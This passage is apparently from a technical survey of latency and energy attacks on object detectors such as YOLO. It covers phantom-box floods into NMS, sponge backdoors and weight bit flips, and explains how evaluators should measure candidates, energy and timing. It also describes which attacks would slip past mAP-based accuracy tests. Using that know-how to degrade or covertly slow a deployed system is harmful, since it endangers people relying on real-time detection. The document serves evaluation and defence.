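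Groundswell does not clearly improve on the trade-off between latency and recall in Phantom Sponges. Xia and colleagues re-ran the older attack on the same card, and its most cautious setting on YOLOv5s gave 13,300 candidates, 24.9 ms and 63% recall, almost the same as Groundswell's results. Its aggressive setting gave 18,900 candidates and 18% recall, close to the original result, so this replication went better than the one by Schoof and colleagues. Groundswell kept more detections than Phantom Sponges on YOLOv8s and slightly fewer on YOLOv11s. Groundswell's main advantage is that each optimization pass took about 50 seconds instead of 250.

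At the same recall, the delay can vary widely between machines. With the cautious setting, Xia and colleagues measured 64% recall for YOLOv5s on each of three graphics cards, but total time rose by 58% on the RTX 3090, 123% on the RTX 4080 and 179% on the RTX 3080.

### Overload makes no attempt to preserve detections

Chen and colleagues dropped the preservation term from their attack, Overload, which optimizes only for higher confidence and computes a separate perturbation for each image. They tested it with 1,000 COCO images on a Jetson NX, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices with limited power. The median combined time for the network and NMS rose about 13-fold on YOLOv5s, from 16.4 to 217.8 ms, and about 11-fold on the smaller YOLOv5n, from 11.5 to 128.9 ms. For most images, more than 20,000 predictions entered NMS.

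Xia and colleagues re-tested Overload and measured recall of 4.5% on both YOLOv5s and YOLOv8s and 2.1% on YOLOv11s. They had adapted the attack to produce one universal perturbation, which it was not designed to do, so these figures are a poor guide to how much recall the original version preserves. Chen and colleagues, who developed Overload, report 44% recall with 20,000 candidates and an L2 budget of only 15.

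In the same comparison, they report an mAP50 (mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5) below 0.001. Other researchers measured 0.513 for YOLOv5s on clean COCO images. The detector could therefore keep nearly half its original detections and still have an mAP50 near zero.

The likely reason is that Overload, unlike Phantom Sponges, keeps raising a prediction's objectness after it passes the confidence threshold, so phantoms can outrank the real objects or push them off the scored list. Recall may also overstate how many original detections survive, because it counts any surviving box that matches an original detection, and some of the thousands of phantoms may match by chance.

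### What mAP would show

Overload is one of the few latency attacks with a reported mAP. For Phantom Sponges, Groundswell and the attack by Schoof and colleagues, the evidence that accuracy survives is recall, measured against the detector's own output on clean images. At 77% recall, almost one in four of the original detections is lost. Even if every phantom detection were ranked last, losses spread evenly over a class with perfect precision and an AP of 0.9 would lower its AP to about 0.69, which an evaluator would notice.

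The real drop could be smaller or larger. An object whose confidence falls from 0.30 to 0.20 counts as lost in the recall figures, but it could still add to mAP, which is measured with a much lower confidence threshold. Because mAP scores each class separately, if all the phantoms were cars, a pedestrian would still add to it, but a real car would rank below the phantoms and add almost nothing.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, come closest to answering this question. They test a proposed defence against latency attacks using mAP50, with the preservation term in Phantom Sponges switched off. On an undefended YOLOv5s, the attack lowered mAP50 from 73.3% to 7.5% on PASCAL VOC, from 51.3% to 8.8% on COCO and from 50.7% to 7.6% on BDD. Their conclusion that latency attacks on detectors reduce accuracy as well as speed is right for the version they tested.

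Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack on PASCAL VOC. With an L2 budget of 10, mAP50 was 72.1%, barely below the clean score. It was 64.2% at a budget of 30, 32.9% at 50 and 7.5% at 70. They attribute the small losses at budgets of 10 and 20 to the perturbation being too weak to turn background into phantom objects, so the attack preserved accuracy mainly where it had little effect. The result at 30 is more informative because Shapira and colleagues used the same budget for their headline attack. The loss of nine points there is noticeable, but similar to that from a mild accuracy attack. The loss might be smaller still with the preservation term switched on, but Wang and colleagues did not test that version.

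Their timings also show that a fall in mAP is a poor measure of slowdown. Overload reduced mAP50 on PASCAL VOC to similarly low levels, 4.5% for YOLOv5s and 7.7% for YOLOv8s. On a Jetson Orin NX, with both models exported to the ONNX format, the attack raised the latency of YOLOv5s from 30.3 to 100.8 ms but that of YOLOv8s only from 30.1 to 33.2 ms, so against YOLOv8s it was in practice an accuracy attack.

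### Attacks that are not in the test image

A backdoor or a change to the weights can escape an accuracy test more easily than a perturbation can. Gu and colleagues describe a "sponge backdoor" in which images with the trigger slow down NMS, while accuracy on clean images stays the same. Sistla, Wen and colleagues instead flip bits of the model's weights in memory (*Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection*), and 31 flips raised YOLOv3's average latency on COCO from 3.5 to 71.6 ms. That attack affects every image, and recall drops significantly as latency grows, but an attacker can carry it out after the accuracy test.

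### Which attacks would an mAP test catch?

An mAP test on attacked images would catch Overload, and also Phantom Sponges and Groundswell at their most aggressive settings, but only because these attacks severely degrade the detections as well as delaying them. The evaluator would conclude that the detector is easy to fool and might never learn that it had also become several times slower.

The cautious settings would probably lower mAP too, though by less, and an evaluator could mistake the result for an ordinary, moderate loss of robustness. An evaluator who accepts a ten-point drop could approve a detector that takes 50% longer per frame.

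The test would miss the backdoor if none of its images contained the trigger, and it would miss bit flips that happen after testing. It would also miss an input perturbation that kept nearly every detection and sent thousands of phantoms into NMS, if those phantoms were ranked low. mAP's definition allows for such an attack, but the published results do not yet include one. In the experiments above, every perturbation that added thousands of candidates also made the detector it was designed for lose about a fifth or more of its original detections.

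## Which counts of work or energy reveal the attack?

The number of candidates entering NMS is the most direct sign of an attack on NMS. It can rise a hundredfold while the network's operation count stays the same, and it should be almost identical on any computer. Running time depends on the processor. When Chen and colleagues ran the same test on several processors, the attack raised the average time per image from 16 to 54 ms on an A100, a data-centre card, but from 23 to 230 ms on a small Jetson board. Two evaluators could therefore report a 3.4-fold and a tenfold slowdown for the same attack on the same model.

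A work count is a count of intermediate items that determines how much computation a stage needs. It depends on software settings but not on the hardware. Doubling the side of YOLOv5's input image from 640 to 1,280 pixels raises the number of predictions from 25,200 to 100,800, and lowering the confidence threshold lets more of them into NMS as candidates. A candidate count means little unless the evaluator also reports the image size and the threshold.

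### The amplification factor

Gu and colleagues define the amplification factor as a cost under attack divided by the same cost on matched clean input:

AF = *M*(*x*′) / median *M*(*x*₀)

Here *x*′ is the attacked input, *M* is the work, energy or time measured, and the median is over a set of clean inputs *x*₀ that the evaluator chose in advance. If the attacker started from a particular image, as in the detector attacks above, the value of *M* for the clean version of that image replaces the median. *M* can be a number of candidates, joules or milliseconds, so an evaluator who reports "an amplification of 10" has to state which of these was measured.

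A matched clean run uses the same model, settings, batch size, hardware and competing load as the attacked run. The choice of clean inputs must not depend on the attacked results, or the attack would influence the baseline it is compared with. Random noise is a useful second control. When Shapira and colleagues added randomly coloured perturbations within the same budgets as their attack, NMS time fell slightly, so noise alone did not cause the slowdown they measured.

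If the attacker has changed the model, the right comparison is with a clean model, not with clean images on the same model. *Sponge poisoning*, a training-time attack, makes a network use more energy on every input, so comparing two images on the poisoned network would show an amplification of about 1. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) instead divides the poisoned network's energy by that of a clean network.

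The ratio is also undefined when the clean value is zero and unreliable when it is close to zero. Such values are common for candidates, since an image of an empty road may produce none. The table shows results from Chen and colleagues for YOLOv5s on the Jetson, at several positions in a ranking of images by running time. Clean and attacked images are ranked separately, so the two values in a row may come from different images, and their ratios are only illustrative.

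| Rank by time | Candidates, clean → attacked | Ratio | Time (ms), clean → attacked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 0 → 4,098 | undefined | 14.1 → 18.7 | 1.3 |
| Median | 28 → 24,000 | 857 | 16.4 → 217.8 | 13.3 |
| 75th percentile | 3 → 24,335 | 8,112 | 16.6 → 264.2 | 15.9 |
| 90th percentile | 234 → 24,778 | 106 | 16.7 → 278.4 | 16.7 |

In the last three rows, the attacked images have almost the same number of candidates, but the ratio ranges from 106 to 8,112 because the clean images had 234 candidates in one case and 3 in another. The top row has no ratio because the clean count is zero. Adding a small constant to both counts would produce one, but its value would depend on the constant. Adding 1 gives 4,099, and adding 0.1 gives 40,981. Gu and colleagues advise against this and recommend reporting the absolute change, here 4,098 candidates, together with the attacked value.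 When the clean value is very small, they ask for it to be reported beside the ratio.

### Candidates going in and boxes coming out

The cost model that Chen and colleagues fitted to their timings, with *C* candidates entering NMS, *B* boxes leaving it and a device constant *s*, is

time = *s*(*C*² + *BC*)

At a fixed *C*, extra surviving boxes can at most double the time, while doubling both *B* and *C* quadruples it.

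Suppose 10,000 candidates enter NMS and 300 boxes leave. The work is then 103 million units of *s*. If all 10,000 boxes survived, it would be 200 million, or 1.94 times as much. If 20,000 candidates entered and 300 boxes still left, it would be 406 million, or 3.94 times as much. An evaluator who counted only the boxes leaving NMS would miss this larger increase in work, but would see a 33-fold increase in boxes when all 10,000 survived.

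On real attacked images, the number of surviving boxes affected running time even less than the formula implies. Chen and colleagues changed the IoU threshold so that NMS deleted either nearly all candidate boxes or none. For YOLOv5s, the median image in the first setting had about 20,600 candidates and 550 surviving boxes, and took 200 ms. In the second, all of the roughly 24,400 candidates survived, and the median time was 245 ms. The formula predicts that NMS time would rise about 2.7-fold, but total time rose by only 23%, and the network's fixed running time is far too small to explain the gap.

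The candidate count doesn't precisely predict time either. In the ranking above, the attacked image at the 10th percentile had 23,112 candidates and took 122 ms, while the slowest had 24,859 and took 294 ms. The formula allows for a difference of about 16%, but the measured times differ by a factor of 2.4. Something other than the two counts, perhaps the state of the device, must account for most of this difference. Work counts are good for detecting an attack and for comparing attacks across machines, but establishing the delay requires measuring time directly.

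The formula fails for small *C*, where fixed overheads dominate. Shapira and colleagues measured 37.1 ms for 19,200 candidates. Scaling that time down quadratically to the 80 candidates of a clean image gives less than a thousandth of a millisecond, but they measured 2.2 ms. Chen and colleagues therefore also give a two-part approximation, in which time is constant up to a GPU-dependent number of candidates *N* and quadratic above it.

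An attack can greatly increase the number of candidates while overhead still accounts for most of the time. The least affected image in the table had 4,098 candidates, 146 times as many as the median clean image, but took only 14% longer.

The count of candidates is also limited by the number of predictions the network makes. YOLOv8 makes 8,400 per image, and on the median image Overload turned 8,313 of them into candidates for the small version, YOLOv8s. That is 99% of the maximum, compared with 95% for YOLOv5s, so a stronger perturbation could not add many candidates to either model. But the 24,000 candidates in YOLOv5s form more than eight times as many pairs, so reporting only the percentages would make the two models look equally exposed.

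### Where a cap sits decides what the count means

Detection software often limits the length of its lists, and where it applies a limit determines what that limit protects. In the Ultralytics code that Gu and colleagues describe, the program filters the predictions by confidence, sorts them, cuts the list to at most *max_nms* entries, runs NMS, and cuts the output to at most *max_det* entries.

The *max_nms* setting is an admission cap, a limit on the number of items that enter a stage. It bounds the stage's work because NMS can compare at most *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs if it admits *K* candidates. A cap of 1,000 would keep the total below 500,000 comparisons, however the attacker changed the image. But the default is 30,000, more than YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can produce at the usual image size, so it never takes effect at that size.

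The *max_det* setting is an emission cap, a limit on the number of results that leave a stage, and its default is 300. On the median image in the table, NMS received 24,000 candidates and kept 2,250 boxes. The program would output 300 of those boxes with the default setting and 10 with a setting of 10, but NMS would already have made the same comparisons in both cases, up to 288 million. A count taken after the emission cap therefore barely reflects the load on NMS. Gu and colleagues make this objection to EVADE, which re-evaluated published attacks and used such a count to judge a defence.

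If the software has a working cap on how many predictions enter NMS, an evaluator needs the count before the cap, which shows how many predictions the attack pushed over the threshold, and the count after it, which shows how many NMS had to process. A cap of 1,000 would, by design, give NMS the same workload whether an attack created 5,000 phantoms or 24,000, so only the count before the cap would show that the second attack was much stronger.

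Admission caps can also cause an attack to reduce accuracy instead of speed. Chen and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues both warn that a strict limit may make the detector lose real objects. This should depend on how the phantoms rank against the real objects, since the program keeps only the top of a sorted list.

An emission cap limits the load on the next stage, which in many systems is a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object across frames. For every frame, a typical tracker compares each active track (an object it is currently following) with each new detection, so 300 tracks and 300 detections form 90,000 pairs. The cap limits the detections, but the number of tracks can keep growing over many frames, so an evaluator has to count active tracks separately.

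### Operations and memory

Engineers usually measure the computation of a neural network in FLOPs, the number of floating-point operations it performs on one input. This count excludes NMS, which runs after the network, so YOLO's amplification factor in FLOPs is exactly 1 whether the network outputs 80 or 24,000 candidates.

FLOPs are more useful for networks that adapt their computation to the input, for instance by skipping layers or discarding unimportant parts of an image. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, describe a score for attacks on such networks:

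attack success = (FLOPs under attack − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum is the number of operations the efficient network needs on the clean image, and the maximum is the number the same network needs without its shortcuts. If the shortcuts reduce the count from 10 billion to 6 billion and an attack raises it to 9 billion, the attack has removed three quarters of the saving. For an ordinary YOLO detector, the minimum and maximum are equal, so the score is undefined.

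Peak memory could reveal an NMS attack, since common GPU versions of NMS store a comparison for every pair of candidates. For 24,000 candidates, that is 576 million entries, which would take up 2.3 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers but only 72 megabytes at one bit each. Peak memory therefore depends heavily on the implementation. The memory figures that Chen and colleagues report, such as 7.5 gigabytes for a batch of 16 images, measure what the attacker needs to compute the perturbations, not what the detector uses under attack.

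### Measuring energy per frame

To measure joules per frame, an evaluator can record a device's power draw over a long run, multiply the average by the duration, and divide by the number of frames. Suppose the network runs for 20 ms per frame on a board drawing 10 watts, which uses 0.2 joules. If an attack adds 40 ms of NMS at 6 watts, the frame uses 0.44 joules. The time has tripled, but the energy has risen only 2.2-fold, because NMS draws less power than the network.

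Brachemi Meftah and colleagues stress that such readings require a controlled environment, isolated from other sources of noise. The evaluator should also say whether the total includes the power that the board draws while waiting for the next frame. Shumailov and colleagues sometimes heated a GPU past the temperature at which it slows itself down, and occasionally crashed its drivers. A slowed chip draws less power but runs for longer, so total energy can still rise.

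Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured energy in their attacks on NMS. Most energy results come from research on attacks on the forward pass, which target chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Many networks produce a lot of zeros because they use ReLU, a function that replaces every negative value with zero. An attacker can try to find an input that produces fewer zeros, so that the chip skips fewer multiplications.

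Researchers generally simulate these chips. *The SkipSponge Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2024) uses a simulator from Shumailov and colleagues that counts arithmetic operations and memory accesses and assigns an amount of energy to each. Te Lintelo and colleagues divide the energy used with zero-skipping by the energy used without it. If an attack raises this ratio from 0.70 to 0.77, it has increased energy use by 10%. From 0.70, the increase can be at most 43%, because at a ratio of 1 there are no zeros left to skip. They prefer the ratio because joules depend on the batch size and the model, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show the total energy used.

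The ceiling helps to explain why sponge examples worked much better on text than on images. Shumailov and colleagues often raised the energy use and latency of language models about 30-fold, mostly by making them process and generate more pieces of text. Image classifiers have no such length to increase, and te Lintelo and colleagues found that energy use rose by no more than 3% on those tested. According to Gu and colleagues, the SkipSponge team also failed to reproduce the original results. SkipSponge, which alters a trained network's parameters instead of its input, raised energy use by up to 13%.

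Shapira and colleagues tried to attack YOLO's forward pass but failed because YOLO has few zero activations to remove. Te Lintelo and colleagues found the same limit when they replaced ReLU in their models with a variant that rarely outputs zero, because energy use was then already close to the maximum without any attack.

Ordinary images can also produce a high count of non-zero values. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that images with nearly uniform colour produced as many non-zero values as optimized sponge examples, or more. A camera facing a blank wall might therefore set off an alarm based on this count. The same image would probably send almost no candidate boxes to NMS, so one count can be high while the other is low.

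### A small ratio and a large increase

Spiking neural networks show why an evaluator should report joules as well as ratios. These networks use energy mainly when their neurons emit pulses. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, applied universal perturbations to spiking networks that classify spoken digits and hand gestures. They estimated energy by counting synaptic operations, the events in which a pulse reaches another neuron, and multiplying the count by 23.6 picojoules, a published figure for the energy per operation on Intel's Loihi chip.

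| Network | Clean energy | Amplification of operations | Added energy per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 59 µJ | 1.24 | 14 µJ |
| Hand gestures | 8,980 µJ | 1.09 | 808 µJ |

The attack with the smaller ratio added about 58 times as much energy, because the gesture network used far more energy before the attack. These estimates leave out static power and the energy used to update each neuron. Including energy use that the attack doesn't change would lower both ratios without changing the energy added by the extra operations.

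An absolute figure also needs context. Raptis and Stratigopoulos calculate an extra 25.5 kilojoules per year at one gesture per second, or about 7 watt-hours. That is roughly half the charge of a phone battery, which hardly matters for a device charged every night but might matter for a sensor with a small sealed battery.

Their results also include an attack that timing measurements would not detect. A separate perturbation for each spoken digit increased the network's synaptic operations 1.61-fold, but its output settled earlier than on clean input and 99.9% of its predictions stayed the same.

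### What each measure catches and misses

| Measure | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates before any cap | Floods of phantom objects aimed at NMS | Tracker load, extra energy in the forward pass, and whether the device actually slows down |
| Candidates after an admission cap | The workload that NMS receives | How far the flood exceeded the cap |
| Boxes leaving NMS, before an emission cap | Phantoms that survive | Phantoms that NMS compared and then deleted |
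| Boxes after an emission cap | The detections that reach the next stage | Any growth in NMS work once the output is full |
| Active tracks | Load that builds up over several frames | Delay inside the detector |
| Network FLOPs | Attacks that stop an adaptive network from taking shortcuts | NMS and tracking |
| Peak memory | Large tables of pairwise comparisons | Extra work that reuses the same memory |
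| Energy per frame | Extra work in any stage that the power reading covers, even without a delay | Which stage caused it, and increases smaller than the measurement noise |

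## How should running time be measured on a device?

An evaluator should time the whole detector on the device that will run it, use the same frames with and without the attack, and report the times for the slowest frames as well as the typical time. Most published speed figures come from procedures designed to compare networks. These procedures often leave out NMS or average over many runs, which can hide the delay a latency attack causes.

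### Which stages the clock should cover

The clock should start when a frame reaches the computer and stop when the next program can read the boxes. Between those moments the system decodes and resizes the image, copies it to the GPU, runs the network, filters the predictions, runs NMS and copies the results back.

Published timings often cover much less. *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026), which profiles image-segmentation models on small GPUs, excludes data transfer and post-processing. *RiO-DETR* (2026) calls its measurement end-to-end latency, but it sets up the input and output memory in advance and times only the network. This is reasonable for comparing DETR-style detectors, which don't use NMS. The same measurement on YOLOv5, which uses NMS, would show almost no change under an attack that quadrupled the response time.

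The omitted stages can take longer than the network even on clean images. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) timed fruit detectors on a Jetson with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up trained networks. In 16-bit arithmetic, the forward pass took about 1.0 ms, but the throughput of 392 to 427 images per second implies 2.3 to 2.6 ms per prediction. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic more than halved the forward pass time but raised throughput by only about 50%.

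Some devices don't allow an evaluator to time each stage. Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, estimated NMS time from the total running time. They timed YOLOv3 on all-black images of 78 sizes, which should produce no candidates, and fitted a line that predicts the neural network's running time from the image size. Subtracting that prediction from the total gave estimates close to the measured NMS time, even when they sent the images to a server over a network. They developed the method for attackers who want to infer a detector's confidence from its timing, but it works equally well for testing.

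### Waiting for the GPU

The main processor sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. A timer that stops when the call returns therefore measures only how long it took to send the work. To time the work itself, the program has to synchronize, or wait for the GPU to finish, before it reads the clock.

Without synchronization, the delay can be assigned to the wrong stage. Suppose the network takes 15 ms, including 1 ms for the handover, and NMS takes 2 ms on a clean image and 30 ms on an attacked one. If the timers aren't synchronized with the device, the network's timer reads 1 ms. NMS can't start until the network's output is ready, so its timer also counts the other 14 ms and reads 16 ms on the clean image and 44 ms on the attacked one. NMS therefore appears to take 2.75 times as long on the attacked image, when it actually takes 15 times as long.

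Synchronizing after every stage corrects this but adds some delay, because the CPU can no longer prepare the next stage while the GPU is working. The stage times and the total should therefore come from separate runs, and the run for the total should synchronize only at the end of each frame.

NVIDIA GPUs can also record time stamps, called CUDA events, as they work through their queue. PyTorch's *Performance Tuning Guide* recommends these over Python's ordinary timer, which also counts Python's overhead and the gaps in which the processor and the GPU wait for each other. That advice suits comparisons between networks, but in a deployed detector the gaps also delay the boxes, and an attack on NMS can lengthen them. A timer on the main processor, stopped after synchronization, should therefore measure the total time, and CUDA events can show how much of it the network takes.

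### Warm-up, clock speed and heat

The first few runs are slow because the software is still loading the model and choosing GPU routines. PyTorch's example discards 5 runs, *RiO-DETR* discards 50, and other papers discard several hundred. NMS needs its own warm-up with some attacked frames, because their many candidates may require far more memory than the program has used before. The time for the first attacked frame should be reported separately, since a deployed system would not have been warmed up on attacked frames.

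GPUs also change their clock speed with load, power and temperature. NVIDIA's *Hardware/Software Environment for Performance Measurements* explains how to lock the clock and warns that timings become unstable if it is left unlocked. A locked GPU still slows down when it overheats or reaches its power limit. NVIDIA's *TensorRT LLM Benchmarking* advises leaving the clock unlocked, because locking it at the maximum can itself cause overheating. An evaluator can reduce both problems by locking the clock at a speed the device can sustain, and logging speed and temperature throughout. *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs*, for example, fixed a Jetson Orin Nano's GPU at 625 MHz in its 15-watt mode.

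*RF-DETR* (2025) attributes much of the variation in published latencies to overheating and power limits, and therefore adds a 200 ms pause between runs. The pause makes results easier to reproduce, but the paper notes that the method isn't designed to measure sustained throughput. When a detector processes video from a camera that records 30 frames per second, the GPU has no 200 ms pauses. The evaluator therefore also needs to run the detector continuously on attacked video for a long time, with the device's normal power settings, and count any slowdown from heat as part of the attack's effect.

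### Batch size and numerical precision

A detector can process several images together as a batch, which often raises throughput but delays each image's result until the whole batch is finished. *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for its smallest detector on an NVIDIA computer for vehicles. One image took 2.3 ms, or 438 images per second, while a batch of eight took 14.0 ms, or 571 images per second. A single-camera system would normally use a batch size of 1.

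When images are processed in batches, one attacked image can also delay the clean images in its batch. Ultralytics' software limits this delay by capping the time spent on NMS. According to Gu and colleagues, it abandons the remaining images in the batch once the cap is reached. The timings then look acceptable even though some images have no boxes, so the evaluator should record how often this happens.

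Numerical precision affects speed and output. *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026) notes that papers on efficient detectors frequently report speed in 16-bit arithmetic but accuracy in 32-bit. *RF-DETR* recommends measuring speed and accuracy on the same exported model, after finding that some YOLO versions lost accuracy in 16-bit form. For latency attacks, the candidate count should come from that model too, because rounding can move a prediction across the confidence threshold.

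### A current example

The timing appendix that Feng and colleagues published in September 2026 is more careful than most. They tested each model on an idle RTX 4090 with 16-bit arithmetic and a batch size of 1, and timed it with CUDA events. What they timed depended on the type of detector:

| Detectors | Stages timed | COCO images |
|---|---|---|
| DETR-style models, including GTR | Forward pass | 1,000 |
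| YOLOv10 and YOLO26, which select their final boxes inside the network | Forward pass | 1,000 |
| YOLOv9, YOLO11 and YOLOv12 | Forward pass and NMS | 5,000 |

The measurements for the last group used all 5,000 validation images because NMS time depends on the number of candidates. This makes the comparison fairer than those in many speed tables, which omit NMS.

An evaluator would still have to change the procedure to measure an attack. Feng and colleagues set the confidence threshold to 0.001, which is usual for accuracy tests but not for deployment. They ran each model in only one process and reported the minimum, mean and median, but no higher percentiles. If an attack delayed one frame in ten by half a second, the median would hardly change.

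### Where NMS runs

The same attack can slow different parts of the hardware on different devices. Wang and colleagues describe an NMS implementation in which the GPU sorts the boxes and computes their overlaps, while the CPU decides which to delete, which requires a data transfer for each candidate. When they profiled attacked runs, GPU computation grew fastest on two Jetson boards, but transfers between the GPU and CPU took most of the time on a laptop GPU and a desktop card. An evaluator who adds up only the GPU's computing time would miss most of the delay on the laptop and desktop.

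They also argue that shared memory bandwidth makes attacks more effective on cloud servers, because an A100 shared with other users fared worse than a desktop card with a single user. That comparison changes both the card and the sharing, so it can't show which caused the difference. Repeating the test on the A100 without other users would separate the two effects.

In a supplement, Wang and colleagues timed Overload on four devices, with the models exported to two software formats. These are the results for YOLOv5s:

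| Device | ONNX, clean → attacked (ms) | Ratio | Added (ms) | TensorRT, clean → attacked (ms) | Ratio | Added (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 Ti laptop | 19.4 → 69.2 | 3.6 | 49.8 | 14.1 → 64.9 | 4.6 | 50.8 |
| 4070 Ti Super | 7.4 → 31.1 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 6.3 → 28.6 | 4.5 | 22.3 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 30.3 → 100.8 | 3.3 | 70.5 | 19.2 → 87.7 | 4.6 | 68.5 |
| Jetson Xavier NX | 57.7 → 447.2 | 7.8 | 389.5 | 30.8 → 418.5 | 13.6 | 387.7 |

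Wang and colleagues report execution times 1.1 to 13.5 times longer across both models, but the two models slowed by very different amounts. YOLOv5s took 3.3 to 13.6 times as long, while YOLOv8s took only 1.03 to 1.4 times as long, an increase of 1 to 4 ms.

On the Xavier NX, the attack delayed YOLOv5s by nearly the same amount in both formats, about 388 ms in one and 390 ms in the other. The ratio still rose from 7.8 to 13.6 with TensorRT, because TensorRT made the clean run faster. The added time hardly changed because Wang and colleagues exported only the network, which left NMS outside both exported models. The table therefore compares two ways of running the network with the same version of NMS. Wang and colleagues report that TensorRT's own NMS plugin also slows down as candidates increase, but they give no timings for it.

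### Comparing the same frames

The clean and attacked runs should use the same frames, so that a busy street in one run isn't compared with an empty road in the other. The evaluator should also alternate between the two conditions or randomize their order, because processing all the clean frames first would leave the chip warmer, and possibly slower, for the attacked ones.

The random-noise control requires a third version of each frame, with noise of the same size as the perturbation. Noise makes compressed images larger and slower to decode. If the clean frames are JPEGs and the attacked frames are PNGs, part of the measured difference may come from the decoder, so all three versions should use the same format.

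Timing one image 30 times measures how much the device's timings vary, but not how the attack performs on other images. Gu and colleagues therefore treat each matched pair of clean and attacked inputs as one independent sample. Shapira and colleagues timed each of 500 images 30 times, which by that standard gave them 15,000 readings but only 500 samples. Even the number of images can overstate the evidence, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and a universal perturbation tested on 500 images is still a single perturbation. Schoof and colleagues got a noticeably weaker perturbation when they re-ran the same attack, so an evaluator should compute several.

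Results for each condition should include the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles (p95 and p99) and the maximum. These should be calculated from individual readings, because averaging the repeated runs for each image hides occasional slow ones. *RiO-DETR* times 1,000 consecutive runs with one pair of CUDA events and divides by 1,000, so a single run that took 200 ms longer than usual would raise its result by only 0.2 ms. *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* reports p99 only for the forward pass. Since that stage does the same work on every image, its p99 reflects variation in the machine rather than differences between images.

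High percentiles also need many frames. With 500 frames, p99 depends on the five slowest, and the maximum always depends on one.

A "twofold slowdown" can refer to two different calculations, as these three frames show:

| Frame | Clean (ms) | Attacked (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| C | 30 | 45 | 1.5 |
| Median | 20 | 40 | 1.5 |

Dividing the attacked median by the clean median gives 2.0, but the median of the three per-frame ratios is 1.5. The ratio of medians compares two sets of timings, so shuffling the frames would not change it. The median of ratios measures how much a typical frame slowed down, and it requires matched frames. Gu and colleagues object to presenting a ratio of medians as though it were a median of ratios. Either figure is legitimate if the evaluator says which one it is.

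### Finding the limit without an attack

An attack shows how slow one perturbation made the detector, but a better perturbation might make it slower. For NMS, the evaluator can measure the range directly with a stress curve:

1. Find the largest number of candidates that the detector can produce. At the usual image size this is 25,200 for YOLOv5 and 8,400 for YOLOv8.
2. Generate synthetic boxes in rising numbers up to that maximum, with confidence scores that pass the filter.
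3. Run the deployed NMS code on each set many times, with its normal settings and caps.
4. Plot the median and the high percentiles against the number of boxes.

The maximum number of candidates entering NMS is higher if the software allows several labels per prediction, because one prediction can then enter more than once. In that case, if the software caps the number of candidates, that cap sets the maximum.

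The test should include both extremes of overlap. Chen and colleagues did this with synthetic boxes, setting the IoU threshold to 1.0 so that every box survived, and separately giving all the boxes identical coordinates. On a Jetson NX, raising the number of candidates increased NMS time up to 20-fold. *Latency NMS Attacks*, the paper that introduced EVADE, also timed NMS on synthetic boxes. Gu and colleagues conclude from its results for NMS on an ordinary processor that an attack could delay YOLOv5 by up to 2 seconds, while YOLOv8's lower maximum kept the delay under 500 ms.

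The curve also shows how many candidates can be processed within a deadline. In Shapira and colleagues' video test, everything except NMS took 21.7 ms per frame, which leaves about 11.6 ms for NMS at 30 frames per second. NMS took 37.1 ms for 19,200 candidates, so if its time grows quadratically, this suggests that about 10,700 would fit. But in another of their tests, around 9,000 candidates took 13 ms, which is already over the limit. An evaluator should therefore measure the curve at many points instead of extrapolating from one.

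Detectors without NMS need a different test. Wang and colleagues tiled images to include up to 100 objects and ran two DETR-style detectors 100 times on each image. The average running time didn't vary significantly with the number of objects.

The highest point on a stress curve isn't a worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper limit on running time that engineers establish by analysis and that must hold for every permitted input and every state of the software and hardware. The curve covers the inputs fairly well because the number of candidates has a known maximum, but it covers only the hardware conditions that occurred during the test. A later run could be slower if another program competes for memory or the chip overheats. Gu and colleagues explain that a sound WCET is especially hard to establish for GPUs because of caches, changing clock speeds and asynchronous work. They also warn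 that a limit derived from ordinary images is unsafe once an attacker can control the amount of work.

### Training a detector to stay within the limit

Wang and colleagues built a defence, called Underload, around the number of candidates that a device can process in time. If *C* candidates enter NMS and *R* is the time left after the network has finished, their model of the deadline is

*aC*² + *bC* < *R*

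The first term is the time for comparing boxes, and *a* is smaller on a faster GPU. The second is the time for transfers, and *b* is smaller when bandwidth is higher. Solving for *C* gives

*C* < (√(*b*² + 4*aR*) − *b*) / 2*a*

The published solution has a minus sign under the square root and omits the final −*b*, so it would allow fewer candidates when more time was available. The error may be only in the printed formula, since the trained detectors did become fast enough.

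Underload retrains the detector on perturbed images. At each step, it computes a small perturbation that disrupts the objectness scores, applies it mainly to the background, and trains the detector to still give the correct output. It targets the background because Wang and colleagues found that phantom objects appear there first and need smaller pixel changes. Training continues until the average number of candidates under attack falls below the device's limit. Because this is an average, some frames could still exceed the limit, and the high percentiles would show how many.

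On a Jetson Orin NX, the defence raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 per second, cutting the time per frame from about 77 to 23 ms. In the supplement's TensorRT test on the same device, it cut the attacked YOLOv5s's time from 87.7 to 19.9 ms, almost the same as on clean images. Gu and colleagues caution that nobody has tested the defences they reviewed, including Underload, against a latency attacker who adapts to them.

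The table shows how the defence changed mAP50, in percent:

| Model and input | PASCAL VOC | COCO | BDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, clean | 73.3 → 68.9 | 51.3 → 43.6 | 50.7 → 34.6 |
| YOLOv5s, under Overload | 4.5 → 53.3 | 7.9 → 36.7 | 4.7 → 26.5 |
| YOLOv8s, clean | 82.5 → 72.6 | 57.7 → 45.7 | 53.4 → 39.3 |

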